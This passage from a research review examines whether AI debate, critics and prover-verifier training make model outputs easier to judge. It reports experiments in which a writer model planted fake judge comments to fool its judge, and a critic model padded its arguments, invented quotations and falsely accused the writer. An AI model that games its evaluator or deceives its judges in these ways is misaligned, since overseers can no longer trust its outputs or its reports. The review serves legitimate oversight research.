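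Without a critic, the writer learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that looked as if the judge or the critic had written them. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Telling the writer to use numbered steps worked worse than training it without a critic, although numbered steps might seem easier to check.

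The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it when the judge rejected them, and it learned to quibble over the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the writer of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

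Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment on easier mathematics by Wells and colleagues, who found that the writer became more accurate but the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the biggest open question is whether the method works where nobody has an answer key.

### Is judging easier than producing?

These methods rely on explanations being easier to judge than to produce. That is true when a reader can check each step and the steps determine the answer. For example, anyone who knows their times tables can spot the error in a step like 5 × 9 = 36.

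But Kenton and colleagues point out that a flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so a judge who spots a flaw may have to solve the problem independently, which would make judging a solution as hard as producing one.

A solution can also contain no faulty steps and still be a poor explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to hard science problems that reach the answer by a shortcut. For example, a model might home in on a number by repeated halving when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Someone who just needs the number may not mind, but a student wouldn't learn the analysis. Of the solutions flagged by a program that looks for faulty steps, only about 42% used such a shortcut. Model judges also missed shortcuts in problems that were too hard for them, so their judging depended partly on their ability to solve the problem.

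Long arguments are harder to judge even when each step is simple. A reader who wrongly doubts 1% of sound steps will doubt at least one step in about 63% of valid 100-step arguments. A model might also write an argument that is persuasive but too tangled for a judge to evaluate. Theorists designed prover-estimator debate to prevent this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used it to train language models on tasks that involve long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

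Clear writing can't help a reader work out a fact like someone's birthday. The reader has to look it up or trust the model, and looking things up doesn't always help. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Can a weak model stand in for a reader?

Many of these experiments use a weaker model in place of a human judge. Kirchner and colleagues provide the best evidence that this substitution can work. They were surprised to find that solutions written for a small verifier also became easier for people to check.

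The result depended on the size of the verifier. When the researchers used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover wrote gibberish, and in one case gave the age of Shawna's father as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers may not have found the best settings for these sizes, and there is no obvious way to work out which verifier size corresponds to a given reader, such as a ten-year-old or a pharmacist.

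A weak model may also be much more accurate than the reader it represents. Before any debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85% of the time, while people in the main debate group chose it 41% of the time. After the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude's fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and the small Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72% to 48%. A researcher who had tested only Gemma would have concluded that debate lowers accuracy.

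Models and people are also likely to fall for different tricks. A comment written to look like the judge's own verdict fooled Kenton and colleagues' judge, but would probably make a person suspicious. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* warns, though, that people may get a check wrong even when told exactly what to do. Models and people share some weaknesses, such as a preference for longer explanations, and a model judge can't train a writer to stop exploiting a weakness that it shares with human readers.

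Kirchner and colleagues compared their verifier with people, but Kim and Lee, Elasky and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues measured their results with models and answer keys. It is still unknown whether the newer methods make explanations easier for people to check.
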